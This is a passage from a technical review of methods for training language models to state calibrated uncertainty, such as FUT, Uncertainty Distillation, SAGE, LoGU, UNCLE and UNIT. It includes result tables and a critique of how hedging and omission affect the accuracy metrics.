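A single extra contradiction nearly always changes the hedge, and the extreme hedges can easily arise by chance. Suppose the model gives an answer 10% of the time and contradicts it otherwise. The chance that none of the other nine samples repeats the answer is $0.9^9$, or 39%, and in that case the training target presents the answer as impossible. An answer that the model gives 90% of the time also has a 39% chance of getting "certain", although "very likely" would be the right hedge.

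There are two ways to add the hedge to an answer. In the woven-in version, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrites the sentence to include the hedge, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*." In the appended version, a template adds a second sentence, "It is very likely." Producing the data for both versions took 15 hours, and fine-tuning one model took about two and a half hours on a single H100 graphics processor.

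Eikema and colleagues trained three open models and tested them on 932 other PopQA questions. They measured faithfulness with cMFG, the score from Yona and colleagues that averages over ten levels of confidence:

| | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Before training, with a prompt to express uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| FUT, appended hedges | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
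| FUT, woven-in hedges | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Woven-in hedges raised every model's score well above what prompting achieved. For Tülu 3, appended hedges did no better than a prompt. A model would score 0.75 by giving every answer a decisiveness of 0.5, and only two of the six trained models exceed that, by a small margin. Although its score alone would not show it, the woven-in version of OLMo 2 13B clearly did not hedge everything equally. It used all nine hedges, from "impossible" for 34% of its answers to "certain" for 2%.

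The frequent use of "impossible" partly reflects how hard PopQA is. Before training, OLMo 2 13B answered only 23.6% of the questions correctly, counting an answer as correct if it contains an accepted name. Accuracy fell to 21.9% with woven-in hedges and 23.1% with appended ones. With 932 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the drop on PopQA may be partly chance. The losses on two other question sets reached 3.6 points.

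The choice of hedging phrases made little difference. OLMo 2 13B scored a cMFG of 0.80 with a different set of nine hedges, running from "highly improbable" to "definite", and also with a random mixture of both sets. The result also did not depend on greedy decoding, as the score was 0.76 with unmodified sampling. Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that uses a small network on top of the language model to output a number instead of a phrase, and it scored 0.81. For the versions that hedge in words, GPT-5 rated how certain each answer sounded. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the researchers' own on 100 answers.

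The published samples show the noise that theory predicts. When asked five times who directed *Anything Else*, the trained model named Woody Allen four times, calling this "certain" once, "very likely" twice and "quite likely" once. In the fifth sample, it named someone else and called that answer almost impossible.

At least 98% of the answers in these experiments make a single claim, so Eikema and colleagues did not split answers into claims when they built the training data. They did not test long answers, which they expect would require careful choices about how to split the text and where to hedge.

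### Before the answer or after it

Hedges woven into the answer worked better than hedges appended to it for all three models. A year earlier, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) had found the opposite in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*. They fine-tuned small and medium versions of Google's Gemini 1.0 on short questions, placing the hedge before, inside or after the answer. Hedges after the answer had the lowest calibration error.

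Their explanation is that a model writes from left to right, so a hedge that comes first can influence the answer. Suppose a model names Aarhus as the birthplace of Jonas Dahl, an invented engineer, 30% of the time and seven other towns 10% of the time each. On the FUT scale, Aarhus is "unlikely" and each of the other towns is "impossible". If the hedge comes first, the seven towns together give "impossible" a probability of 70%, so greedy decoding writes "It is impossible that" and then names one of them. If the hedge comes last, greedy decoding picks Aarhus and adds "It is unlikely."

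Both sentences are faithful, so a faithfulness score would not penalise the first, but the second contains the better guess. Most of the woven-in hedges that Eikema and colleagues show do come first. That version is also slightly less accurate on PopQA, which fits this explanation, though the difference is within the margin of error.

The two findings need not conflict, because Chaudhry and colleagues measured whether the hedges matched the truth, while Eikema and colleagues measured whether they matched the model's samples. The two studies also used different models and phrases. Eikema and colleagues suggest that their hedges, which were woven into the answer, were easier to learn because they read more naturally than hedges in a separate sentence.

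### Asking the model to judge its own answer

Chaudhry and colleagues did not use sample agreement. They showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{true}) + P(\text{false})}.$$

This judgement needs one short extra call per answer and no comparisons between samples. It measures whether the model judges an answer correct when shown it, whereas agreement measures how often the model produces that answer. A model might rarely produce a correct answer, such as the name of a minor composer, and still judge it correct when shown it.

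Chaudhry and colleagues sampled four answers per question, scored them using the model's own judgements of whether they were true, and corrected the scores using questions with known answers. They then converted each score into a phrase, using a table based on a survey of how people understand words of probability. The fine-tuned models were well calibrated on new questions from TriviaQA and unambiguous questions from AmbigQA. Before fine-tuning, the judgements were more accurate in the larger model and in models without assistant training. Even after the correction, they were poor on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. A model that repeats a popular misconception will probably also judge it to be true. Chaudhry and colleagues left TruthfulQA out of the training.

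Small models may not be able to judge their own answers. *Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested such judgements with two instruction-tuned models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the judgements separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.55. Sample agreement is therefore the safer source of uncertainty estimates for models of this size.

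### Correcting the frequencies before training

A model's sampled answers often agree with each other more than their accuracy justifies. If a model gives the same answer in 95% of its samples, and answers with that much agreement are right 70% of the time, the training target can express 95% confidence, as in FUT, or 70%, as in the work of Hager and colleagues, whose experiments show what correcting for accuracy adds.

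They took 20,000 questions from MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and 20,000 from SocialIQA, which asks about social situations. For each question they sampled 100 answers and recorded the share $f$ that chose each option. They then fitted a curve $c$ that never falls as $f$ rises and that minimises

$$\sum_i \bigl(c(f_i) - z_i\bigr)^2,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is *isotonic regression*, which Chaudhry and colleagues also used. The corrected values fall into five equal ranges, each with a label from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and the label goes after the answer in the training target.

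The curve can only correct confidence on average. If unanimous answers are right 85% of the time, it gives all of them a confidence of about 0.85, including the 15% that are wrong. Errors that a model repeats in every sample therefore lower the confidence of every unanimous answer, but the scores don't distinguish these errors from correct unanimous answers.

After fine-tuning, each model wrote one answer with a label. The table compares how well different scores separated right from wrong answers, measured by AUROC:

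| | Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | Llama 3.2 3B, SocialIQA | Ministral 8B, MMLU | Ministral 8B, SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty Distillation | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Spread of 20 samples drawn for each test question | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Average token probability | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Confidence stated when asked, without training | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The trained models did better in one pass than the same models did with 20 samples per question, although Ministral's advantage was small. Their training data drew on 100 samples per question and on the correct answers, which may explain how they beat the kind of signal they learned from. Answers labelled "high" or "very high" were right 76% to 83% of the time. The effect on overall accuracy is unclear. Accuracy was 1 to 8 points lower than when the untrained models answered and stated a confidence,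 but ranged from 3 points lower to 5 points higher compared with the untrained models behind the token-probability scores.

Without the correction, Llama's AUROC on SocialIQA fell from 0.78 to 0.68. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, and AUROC depends only on order, so the drop probably comes from the use of five labels. If most frequencies lie above 0.8, nearly all the uncorrected targets are "very high confidence", which leaves the model little to learn. The correction spreads the targets over several labels.

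The correction made no difference for two smaller models whose frequencies already matched their accuracy. It slightly reduced AUROC, from 0.883 to 0.873, for a third model that had already trained on the questions used for the correction. The correction should therefore use questions the model has not seen, since accuracy on familiar questions does not reliably predict accuracy on new ones.

In their main experiments, Hager and colleagues trained on the correct answer and at most one wrong answer per question. Raising the limit on wrong answers from zero to three in a smaller model increased AUROC from 0.72 to 0.76 but reduced accuracy from 53% to 45%. Wrong answers give the model examples of low confidence but also teach it to give those answers. In a related model that had already trained on these tasks, extra wrong answers barely affected accuracy. Eikema and colleagues instead keep the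 model's own mix of right and wrong answers, at least before they balance the data.

The method takes a lot of computation to prepare. Drawing the samples for SocialIQA took 350 hours on A100 graphics processors, mainly because each question needs 100 answers.

### Which disagreements should count

The share of samples that give the most common answer doesn't reflect how the other samples are distributed. If five of ten samples agree, the share is 0.5 whether the other five agree on another answer or give five different ones. *Semantic entropy* accounts for this by grouping answers with the same meaning and measuring how evenly the samples spread over the groups. But each answer either belongs to a group or doesn't, so a slight difference in wording can change the score sharply.

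*Kernel language entropy* avoids groups. It starts from a table of similarities between all pairs of $K$ samples, with 1 for identical texts, and divides every entry by $K$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$ of this matrix are never negative and add up to 1, like probabilities, so one can compute their entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i.$$

The result is 0 if all the samples are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The weakness of this measure is that the similarities come from a general-purpose language model. The model may rate two solutions as almost the same even if one ends in "option A" and the other in "option B", and it may do the same with the answers 52 and 53.

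*SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026) reduces the similarity of two samples whenever their final answers differ, in the simplest case by multiplying it by a constant $c$ between 0 and 1. Without this reduction, two samples with a similarity of 0.9 but different answers give eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05 and an entropy of only 0.29. With $c = 0.3$, the similarity drops to 0.27 and the entropy rises to 0.95. To decide whether answers differ, *SAGE* compares letters for multiple choice, compares normalised values for numbers, and checks whether formulas are equivalent.

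Their training does not use plain SFT. For each question the model writes several answers, each with its own statement of uncertainty, and the loss is

$$-\sum_i w_i \log P(v_i \mid x, z_i),$$

where $x$ is the question, $z_i$ the answer and $v_i$ the words that express uncertainty. The weight $w_i$ is larger the closer the statement comes to the target. Although Shi and colleagues contrast their approach with SFT, this loss is a weighted form of the SFT loss that covers only the uncertainty wording. Leaving the answers out of the loss should help to preserve them, but offers no guarantee, since the same parameters produce both.

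With Qwen2.5 1.5B, they kept this training fixed and changed only the target. The table gives the accuracy of the half of the answers with the least stated uncertainty:

| Target | TriviaQA | MATH-500 (mathematics) | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 54% | 72% | 18% |
| Kernel language entropy | 52% | 72% | 18% |
| SAGE | 65% | 74% | 57% |

The gain is clear on TriviaQA and slight in mathematics. The very large difference on MMLU-Pro is harder to interpret, because the models also seem to differ in overall accuracy, which a better ranking of answers by uncertainty cannot explain. The model trained with SAGE was right on 41% of the four-fifths of questions where it was least uncertain, so it must have answered at least 33% of all questions correctly. The model trained with kernel entropy was right on only 16% of its least uncertain four-fifths, and its stated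 uncertainty was unrelated to correctness, so its overall accuracy was probably also about 16%.

The calibration figures need similar care. Shi and colleagues report a Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, of 0.020 on MATH-500. Their accuracy figures imply that 26% of the most confident half of the answers were wrong, while 40% of the next three-tenths were right. Given these wrong answers in the more confident group and right answers in the less confident one, no set of confidences could have a Brier score below 0.06 against right-or-wrong outcomes. The reported score therefore probably measures the distance from the agreement target, which makes it closer to a measure of faithfulness than of calibration.

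SAGE also assigns one uncertainty to the whole question. If nine sampled answers are Aarhus and one is Odense, the entropy is low, so the target is low uncertainty for both towns. FUT would label Aarhus "very likely" and Odense "impossible". SAGE's target would teach the model false confidence in its rare answers, though the difference matters less if the model always gives its most common answer.

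*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) keeps the general-purpose similarities and corrects the entropy afterwards, using a curve fitted to right and wrong answers. Qwen2.5 7B is then trained by reinforcement learning to state the corrected value after its answer. On TriviaQA and a second question set, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.07. A reward based directly on whether each answer was right gave a higher ECE (0.16) but separated right from wrong answers slightly better (AUROC 0.83 against 0.82). In this experiment, agreement mainly improved how closely the stated confidence matched accuracy, not how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones.

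### Which choices have been tested in long answers

Summary distillation is the only one of these methods that trains on paragraphs. The comparisons between prompting, imitation and reinforcement learning therefore include results for long answers, while the other comparisons come from questions with one answer. Several of the choices would need to change for long answers.

FUT's counting method is the clearest example. In a biography, it would label the claim about Ilse Varga's prize "certain" because none of the other samples contradicts it.

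The advantage of placing a hedge after the answer also depends on the answer ending there. In a paragraph, a hedge after one claim can influence the next claim. A separate sentence such as "It is likely" is also ambiguous if the sentence before it makes several claims. LoVeC, the method of Zhang and colleagues, puts a confidence score after each sentence of a long answer, but the score is ambiguous in the same way when a sentence makes several claims.

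Extending the true-or-false judgement to long answers might take little compute. A biography with 35 claims would need 35 short calls, whereas checking each claim against ten samples would need about 350 comparisons. Chaudhry and colleagues tested the judgement only on single claims, and the weak results for small open models suggest that it would need a fairly capable model. SAGE would need a way to decide when two samples disagree about a particular claim, because a biography has no final answer to extract.

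Correcting frequencies for accuracy is simple with multiple-choice questions, because a program can compare each answer with the key. Hager and colleagues leave answers with several claims to future work. In a biography, a person or program has to check whether each claim is true before anyone can fit the curve that corrects the frequencies, so even a method that starts from the model's own samples would need a fact-checker for part of its data.

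## Training on a fact-checker's verdicts

A fact-checker can flag a false claim even if the model repeats it in every sample. LoGU, which Yang and colleagues posted in October 2024 and revised in June 2025, uses a fact-checker's verdicts to decide which claims in a long answer to hedge. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three kinds of request: biographies, LongFact's questions on 38 topics, and WildHallu's requests to describe things that came up in users' conversations with chatbots. LoGU teaches a model whether to hedge a claim, but not how strongly to hedge it.

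### How LoGU builds its training answers

LoGU builds its training answers from verdicts, as in the example of Ilse Varga. GPT-4o splits each of the model's answers into atomic claims and checks them against retrieved passages. It then turns some of the unsupported claims into statements such as "I am not sure when" and joins the result into a fluent text. The only labels are supported and unsupported, so a true claim that the passages don't mention counts as unsupported. The scores below treat every unsupported claim as false.

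An answer with $S$ supported claims can have at most $\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}S$ hedged claims, where $\alpha$ is the desired share of hedged claims. The usual setting of $\alpha = 0.2$ allows one hedge for every four supported claims. Mistral's biographies average 17.7 supported and 27.9 unsupported claims, so the cap allows about 4.4 hedges, and the other 23.5 unsupported claims are left out of the training target. The biography targets therefore mostly teach Mistral to omit claims. Its LongFact answers average 28.4 supported and 4.55 unsupported claims, so GPT-4o can hedge all the unsupported ones within the cap.

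The program randomly picks which claims to hedge and makes up to five versions of each answer. A wrong birth date is therefore as likely to be removed as a wrong detail about a minor award, although readers are more likely to notice that the date is missing.

The deliberately wrong version for DPO asserts all $N$ unsupported claims and hedges at most $\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}N$ supported ones. By the published definition, it omits the remaining supported claims. The wrong version of an average Mistral biography would assert 28 false claims, hedge seven true ones and assert no true ones. The three-way ranking places the good version above the original, which teaches the model to hedge or omit false claims, and the original above the wrong version, which teaches it to keep asserting true ones.

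The versions also differ in length. For an average LongFact answer, the good version and the original each have about 33 claims, while the wrong version has about six. A model could lower its loss on many of these pairs by learning to prefer longer answers, without getting better at recognising doubtful claims.

Yang and colleagues trained only small additions to the models' attention layers. Earlier research suggests that transformers store facts mainly in other layers, so this training should change how a model expresses its knowledge without changing the knowledge itself.

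### Accuracy compared with prompting

*Factual accuracy* is the share of an answer's asserted claims that are supported. Yang and colleagues compared LoGU with four kinds of prompt: a plain instruction to express uncertainty, the same instruction with ten example answers, ten pairs of good and bad answers, and a request to draft an answer and then revise it. The table covers biographies. Most of the counts of correct claims are calculated from the published accuracy $A$ by multiplying the published number of false claims by $A/(1-A)$.

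| | Mistral 7B, accuracy | Mistral 7B, correct / false claims | Llama 3 8B, accuracy | Llama 3 8B, correct / false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.8% | 17.7 / 27.9 | 51.9% | 22.0 / 20.4 |
| Instruction | 43.6% | 17.2 / 22.3 | 53.8% | 17.4 / 14.9 |
| Ten example answers | 41.7% | 16.3 / 22.8 | 58.7% | 16.6 / 11.7 |
| Ten pairs of answers | 40.3% | 17.5 / 25.9 | 60.6% | 15.2 / 9.9 |
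| Draft and revise | 38.3% | 16.9 / 27.2 | 51.8% | 20.2 / 18.8 |
| LoGU, SFT only | 54.5% | 13.6 / 11.4 | 58.5% | 16.2 / 11.5 |
| LoGU, SFT and DPO | 65.4% | 12.3 / 6.5 | 71.4% | 12.1 / 4.8 |

After both training stages, each model was more accurate than with any of the prompts. But for Llama, SFT on about 37,000 examples did no better than putting ten examples in the prompt, so the whole advantage came from DPO. The prompts may also have been weaker than necessary, since the one example answer that Yang and colleagues print, about a Kenyan health platform, leaves out details instead of hedging.

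The accuracy gains were smaller on the other two sets of requests, where the models already made fewer mistakes. Mistral's accuracy rose from 86.2% to 91.3% on LongFact and from 71.5% to 84.4% on WildHallu. Accuracy also rose on ASQA, a question set not used in training. On LongFact, Mistral made slightly fewer false claims per answer with a plain instruction than after training (1.85 against 2.09), but the instruction also cut correct claims to about 14, compared with 21.8 after training.

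GPT-4o checked the claims for both the training data and the test. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from the trained model learning which claims GPT-4o tends to reject, whether or not they are false.

### What happened to the claims

The accuracy of Mistral's biographies before training was

$$\frac{17.7}{17.7 + 27.9} = 38.8\%.$$

After training it was

$$\frac{12.3}{12.3 + 6.54} = 65.3\%,$$

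which matches the reported 65.4% except for rounding. The trained model's biographies also contain 6.32 hedged claims each, which do not appear in the fraction. Counting them in the denominator gives the last column below.

| Mistral 7B | Correct | False | Hedged | Accuracy | Correct share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, before | 17.7 | 27.9 | 0 | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Biographies, after | 12.3 | 6.54 | 6.32 | 65.4% | 48.9% |
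| LongFact, before | 28.4 | 4.55 | 0 | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| LongFact, after | 21.8 | 2.09 | 5.35 | 91.3% | 74.6% |
| WildHallu, before | 20.8 | 8.31 | 0 | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| WildHallu, after | 18.9 | 3.49 | 4.50 | 84.4% | 70.3% |

Most of the improvement came from leaving claims out. The biographies lost 21.4 false claims each and gained only 6.3 hedges. Even if every hedge replaced a false claim, the other 15 were dropped, as expected from the training targets. The biographies also shrank from 401 to 256 tokens.

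The omissions were selective, however. The trained Mistral lost 77% of its false claims and 31% of its correct ones, whereas hedging or dropping claims at random would have left its expected accuracy unchanged. Llama lost more of its correct claims, which fell by 45%, from 22.0 to 12.1. On LongFact, Mistral lost more correct claims (6.6 per answer) than false ones (2.5), yet its accuracy still rose. Yang and colleagues conclude that training preserves the amount of information on LongFact and WildHallu, but they count "I am not sure when" as a piece of information.

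Leaving hedged claims out of the denominator also makes heavy hedging pay. Suppose $c$ of an answer's $n$ asserted claims are correct. Hedging one more claim, which has a probability $p$ of being correct, changes the expected accuracy from $c/n$ to $(c-p)/(n-1)$. The second number is higher whenever

$$p < \frac{c}{n}.$$

At 65% accuracy, the model can raise its score by hedging a claim that is 60% likely to be true, and at 91% accuracy, by hedging even one that is 90% likely to be true. It could keep raising its score this way until it asserted only the claims it was surest of.

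The same problem affects the comparison with post-hoc hedging, which adds hedges after the model has written its answer. Yang and colleagues scored Mistral's claims by semantic entropy or by the model's own true-or-false judgement, and GPT-4 then hedged the 10% that scored as least certain. Accuracy on biographies reached 41.7% with semantic entropy and 45.1% with the judgements, far below LoGU's 65.4%. But 10% of a biography's claims is fewer than five, and even if all of those had been false, hedging them would have raised accuracy only to about 43%. The 45.1% is slightly above this limit, so the rewriting or the second fact-check presumably changed other claims too. A fair comparison would let both methods hedge the same number of claims.

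### Does a hedge fall on something the model gets wrong?

A model could raise its accuracy by omitting weak claims and still put its hedges in the wrong places. Yang and colleagues therefore also measure *uncertain accuracy*. They turn each hedged claim into a short question, such as "When was the company founded?", and ask the model. A wrong answer means that the hedge was justified:

$$\text{uncertain accuracy} = \frac{\text{hedged claims the model gets wrong when asked}}{\text{hedged claims}}.$$

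They exclude vague hedges, such as "I am not sure about her early life", because no short question matches them. These are the results for Mistral:

| | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to express uncertainty | 76.6% | 29.9% | 48.6% |
| Post-hoc, true-or-false judgement | 72.6% | 26.8% | 44.2% |
| Post-hoc, semantic entropy | 83.1% | 36.3% | 53.1% |
| LoGU, SFT only | 77.1% | 43.5% | 51.1% |
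| LoGU, SFT and DPO | 80.7% | 54.6% | 61.8% |
| False claims before training, for comparison | 61.2% | 13.8% | 28.5% |

The last row is roughly what random hedging would score. Most of Mistral's claims in biographies are false, so even random hedges would usually fall on a false one. This makes LoGU's 80.7% on biographies less impressive than its 54.6% on LongFact, which is four times the rate of false claims there. Semantic entropy did slightly better than LoGU on biographies, although Yang and colleagues write that LoGU beat the post-hoc methods on every set.

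Uncertain accuracy doesn't penalise missing hedges. A biography with 30 false claims and a single well-placed hedge would score 100%.

The measure also assumes that a wrong short answer reveals uncertainty. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked each of three models (7 to 9 billion parameters) the same trivia questions six times. Each model got 29% to 32% of the questions wrong all six times, about two-thirds right all six times, and fewer than 4% right only some of the time. A single attempt is therefore a fairly reliable test of whether a model of this size will answer correctly. But the test can't distinguish a model that is wrong every time because it is guessing from one that has firmly learned something false.

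Models can be confident in a wrong answer even when they can produce the right one. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked it to be truthful and accurate. Such switches affected 4% to 14% of the questions the models had answered correctly six times out of six. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured the certainty of such errors by token probabilities and by semantic entropy. They set the threshold for "certain" where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, and 10% to 40% of the errors still counted as certain. A hedge on such an answer would count as justified, although the model was not uncertain by these measures.

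A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared ways of ranking correct answers above incorrect ones in three models. Scores computed from the models' internal states revealed on average 40% more knowledge than the best scores based on their outputs.

Short questions can also make a sensible hedge look unjustified. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models for 3,000 facts, both one at a time and in groups of five. The answers were both right or both wrong for only 73% to 78% of the facts, and nearly every model did better on the single questions. In the grouped answers, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. If a model hedges the fifth fact in a long answer but gets it right when asked separately, uncertain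 accuracy counts the hedge as a mistake, even though the model might well have been wrong in the long answer.

Uncertain accuracy is best read as the share of hedged facts that the model would get wrong if asked directly. This is useful to a reader, but it does not show that the hedges came from uncertainty within the model.

### A stricter test with a fixed list of facts

In an open-ended biography, a model can avoid a difficult fact by not mentioning it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UNCLE*, prevented this by listing the facts to cover in each request, such as a film's director, producer and release date. They also defined unknown facts more strictly, counting a fact as unknown only if the model got the short question wrong in all five attempts. If a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, a single attempt labels the fact unknown half the time, but five attempts do so only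 3% of the time.

They retrained both models in the manner of LoGU, with SFT and DPO on long answers, and compared them with the untrained models instructed to express uncertainty. The published rates imply these counts for every 100 facts requested:

| | Correct | False | Hedged | Hedges that fall on unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instruction | 57 | 42 | 1 | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 38 | 36 | 26 | 60% |
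| Mistral 7B, instruction | 52 | 46 | 2 | 47% |
| Mistral 7B, trained | 39 | 34 | 26 | 60% |

About 38% of the facts were classed as unknown for Llama and 42% for Mistral, so the few hedges that the instruction produced were placed little better than at random. After training, hedges were far more common and better placed. But Llama stated 19 fewer correct claims and only six fewer false ones, and its factual accuracy fell from 58.0% to 51.5%. Mistral's correct and false claims fell by about the same number, and its accuracy barely changed. Of the facts classed as known from the five attempts, the share stated correctly fell from 82% to 58% for Llama and from 79% to 62% for Mistral.

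These results look much worse than those from 2024. A likely reason is that the fixed list prevents the omissions that produced most of the earlier gain. The addition of diseases, companies and astronomical objects to the earlier subjects, people and films, may also have contributed.

### Training with DPO alone, and other hedging ratios

SFT is meant to make the model willing to hedge, and DPO to make it hedge the right claims. To see whether both stages are necessary, Yang and colleagues also trained the models with DPO alone. On biographies:

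| | Mistral 7B, accuracy | Mistral 7B, uncertain accuracy | Llama 3 8B, accuracy | Llama 3 8B, uncertain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 54.5% | 77.1% | 58.5% | 69.7% |
| DPO only | 68.7% | 76.6% | 74.8% | 62.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 65.4% | 80.7% | 71.4% | 70.9% |

DPO alone gave the highest accuracy but placed hedges less well than SFT and DPO together, and uncertain accuracy fell in the same way on LongFact and WildHallu. Yang and colleagues add that the DPO-only models did not express uncertainty effectively. This would make sense if DPO mainly taught the models to drop doubtful claims, while SFT taught them to admit ignorance. DPO also depends more on which model's answers supply the data, since Llama did slightly worse after DPO on data made from Mistral's answers.

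Another experiment varied the hedging ratio $\alpha$ in Mistral's SFT data. Accuracy on biographies was 54.5% at 0.2, 51.8% at 0.4, 52.9% at 0.6 and 47.0% at 0.8. Accuracy stayed between 87.3% and 88.6% on LongFact, and between 78.3% and 79.7% on WildHallu. Uncertain accuracy was highest at 0.2 on biographies and WildHallu, but hardly varied on LongFact. Human raters found the final model's answers more helpful at 0.2 than at 0.6.

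The cap explains why the LongFact results were so flat. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the cap already allows more hedges than an average LongFact answer has false claims, so a higher ratio changes few of the targets. LongFact supplied about three-quarters of the SFT examples, so most of the training data stayed nearly the same throughout the experiment. In biographies, a higher ratio turns omissions into hedges. The experiment therefore mainly compares leaving a false claim out with admitting ignorance about it, and leaving it out gave slightly higher accuracy. Ratios below 0.2 might raise accuracy further, but the reader would learn less about what is missing.

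### Stating a fact and then doubting it

Yang and colleagues show three answers about Aegon the Conqueror, a king in George R. R. Martin's fantasy novels. The original model gives many false details, but also a birth year, 27 BC, that they mark as correct. After SFT, the model says it doesn't know the exact time of his birth. After DPO, it writes that he was "born in Dragonstone in 27 BC, though I am not sure when exactly". They present this last answer as an improvement because it keeps the correct date, but a reader can't tell whether the model doubts the year or only lacks the month and day.

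Claim-by-claim scoring largely misses the problem because it counts the year as a correct claim and the doubt as a separate hedged one. Neither measure checks whether the two are consistent.

The training targets contain similar contradictions. One says the queen of Thailand received the title of Queen Consort, then says the model does not know her specific royal title. Another says Leibniz developed calculus independently of Newton, but that the model is not sure whether he invented "the Leibniz calculus". Such sentences can arise when an answer makes two overlapping claims and the fact-checker supports only one of them. GPT-4o has to include every claim on its list when it assembles the text, so it joins the two with "although", and the model learns the pattern. Merging or removing overlapping claims before this step might prevent the problem.

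### From verdicts to numerical confidence

Later methods use verdicts to train the model to state a numerical confidence instead of a yes-or-no hedge. LoVeC (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to score each sentence, with a fact-checker's scores as targets. It uses either reinforcement learning or DPO on pairs that contain the same sentences with correct and random scores. On a fixed set of biographies, the DPO version of Llama 3 8B had a calibration error of 0.07, against 0.30 for a method that compares repeated samples, but it ranked the sentences only slightly better (a rank correlation with factuality of 0.66 against 0.64). *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) introduced CURE, which trains the model to list atomic claims, each with its own confidence. The model then writes the final answer from the claims above a chosen threshold. A larger model corrects the confidences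 to match the verdicts, and DPO trains the model to prefer the corrected list. A separate stage then rewards correct claims without updating the confidence scores, because training both together had pushed about 95% of the scores above 0.9. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. On the biographies, the stated confidences separated true claims from false ones no better than the original model's token probabilities (an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.69), and their calibration error was higher (0.19 against 0.12). On FactBench, a set of requests drawn from real conversations with chatbots, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.67.

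## Training answers that drop or weaken uncertain claims

LoGU's gain in accuracy came mostly from the trained models leaving out false claims, not from the hedges. Other researchers use no hedges and instead train a model on answers that omit whatever it seems not to know or replace it with a vaguer claim. Two of these methods start from human-written answers. Claims in those answers that are unfamiliar to the model are usually true, but training on them can still do harm. For example, one well-known training answer cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for a statement about brain cells, and a model has probably seen that citation too rarely to remember it. Training on this answer may teach the model to produce citations it cannot recall.

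### UNIT

The citation is an example from Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*. Their method, UNIT, scores each claim in a human-written answer by the probability that the model gives to its words. For every token, the model lists the likeliest alternatives, and a classifier sorts them into those that keep the meaning, those that contradict it and those that make a different kind of statement. The last group drops out of the calculation. The uncertainty of a claim $c$ is

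$$u(c) = 1 - \prod_{x \in c} \frac{P_{\text{same}}(x)}{P_{\text{same}}(x) + P_{\text{contra}}(x)},$$

where $P_{\text{same}}(x)$ is the total probability of the options that keep the meaning at token $x$, and $P_{\text{contra}}(x)$ that of the options that contradict it.

Suppose a training answer says that Ilse Varga, the invented botanist, was born in 1891. After "born in", the model gives "1891" a probability of 0.3, "1894" 0.2 and "Szeged" 0.4. The calculation leaves out "Szeged" because it is a place, not a year. Dividing the probability of "1891" by the total for both years gives 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If this ratio is 1 for every other word in the claim, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4.

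This method doesn't require generating repeated answers, but its score for each word depends on the text before it. If the answer already mentions that Varga turned 30 in 1921, the model can calculate her birth year, and a claim giving that year will score as familiar even if the model had learned nothing about her.

Wu and colleagues label the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the training data as uncertain, whatever the model's overall level of uncertainty. UNIT has two variants. In UNIT-cut, an auxiliary model rewrites each answer without the uncertain claims, or replaces it with an apology if no claims remain. UNIT-ref keeps the answer unchanged and adds a note at the end listing the uncertain claims. If there are more than ten, the note is only a statement that most of the answer is doubtful.

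The table shows the effect of removing uncertain claims when the training data were LFRQA, a collection of long human-written answers from seven fields. GPT-4o scored informativeness by comparing each answer with one from a model trained on other human-written answers. A score of 50 means the two were equally informative.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, original answers | Llama 3.1 8B, UNIT-cut | Qwen2.5 14B, original answers | Qwen2.5 14B, UNIT-cut |
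|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims, biographies | 50.2% | 70.5% | 49.6% | 54.4% |
| Supported claims, WildHallu | 73.8% | 88.9% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| Informativeness, biographies | 15.6 | 10.0 | 47.5 | 39.7 |
| Informativeness, WildHallu | 18.8 | 10.5 | 39.9 | 45.2 |

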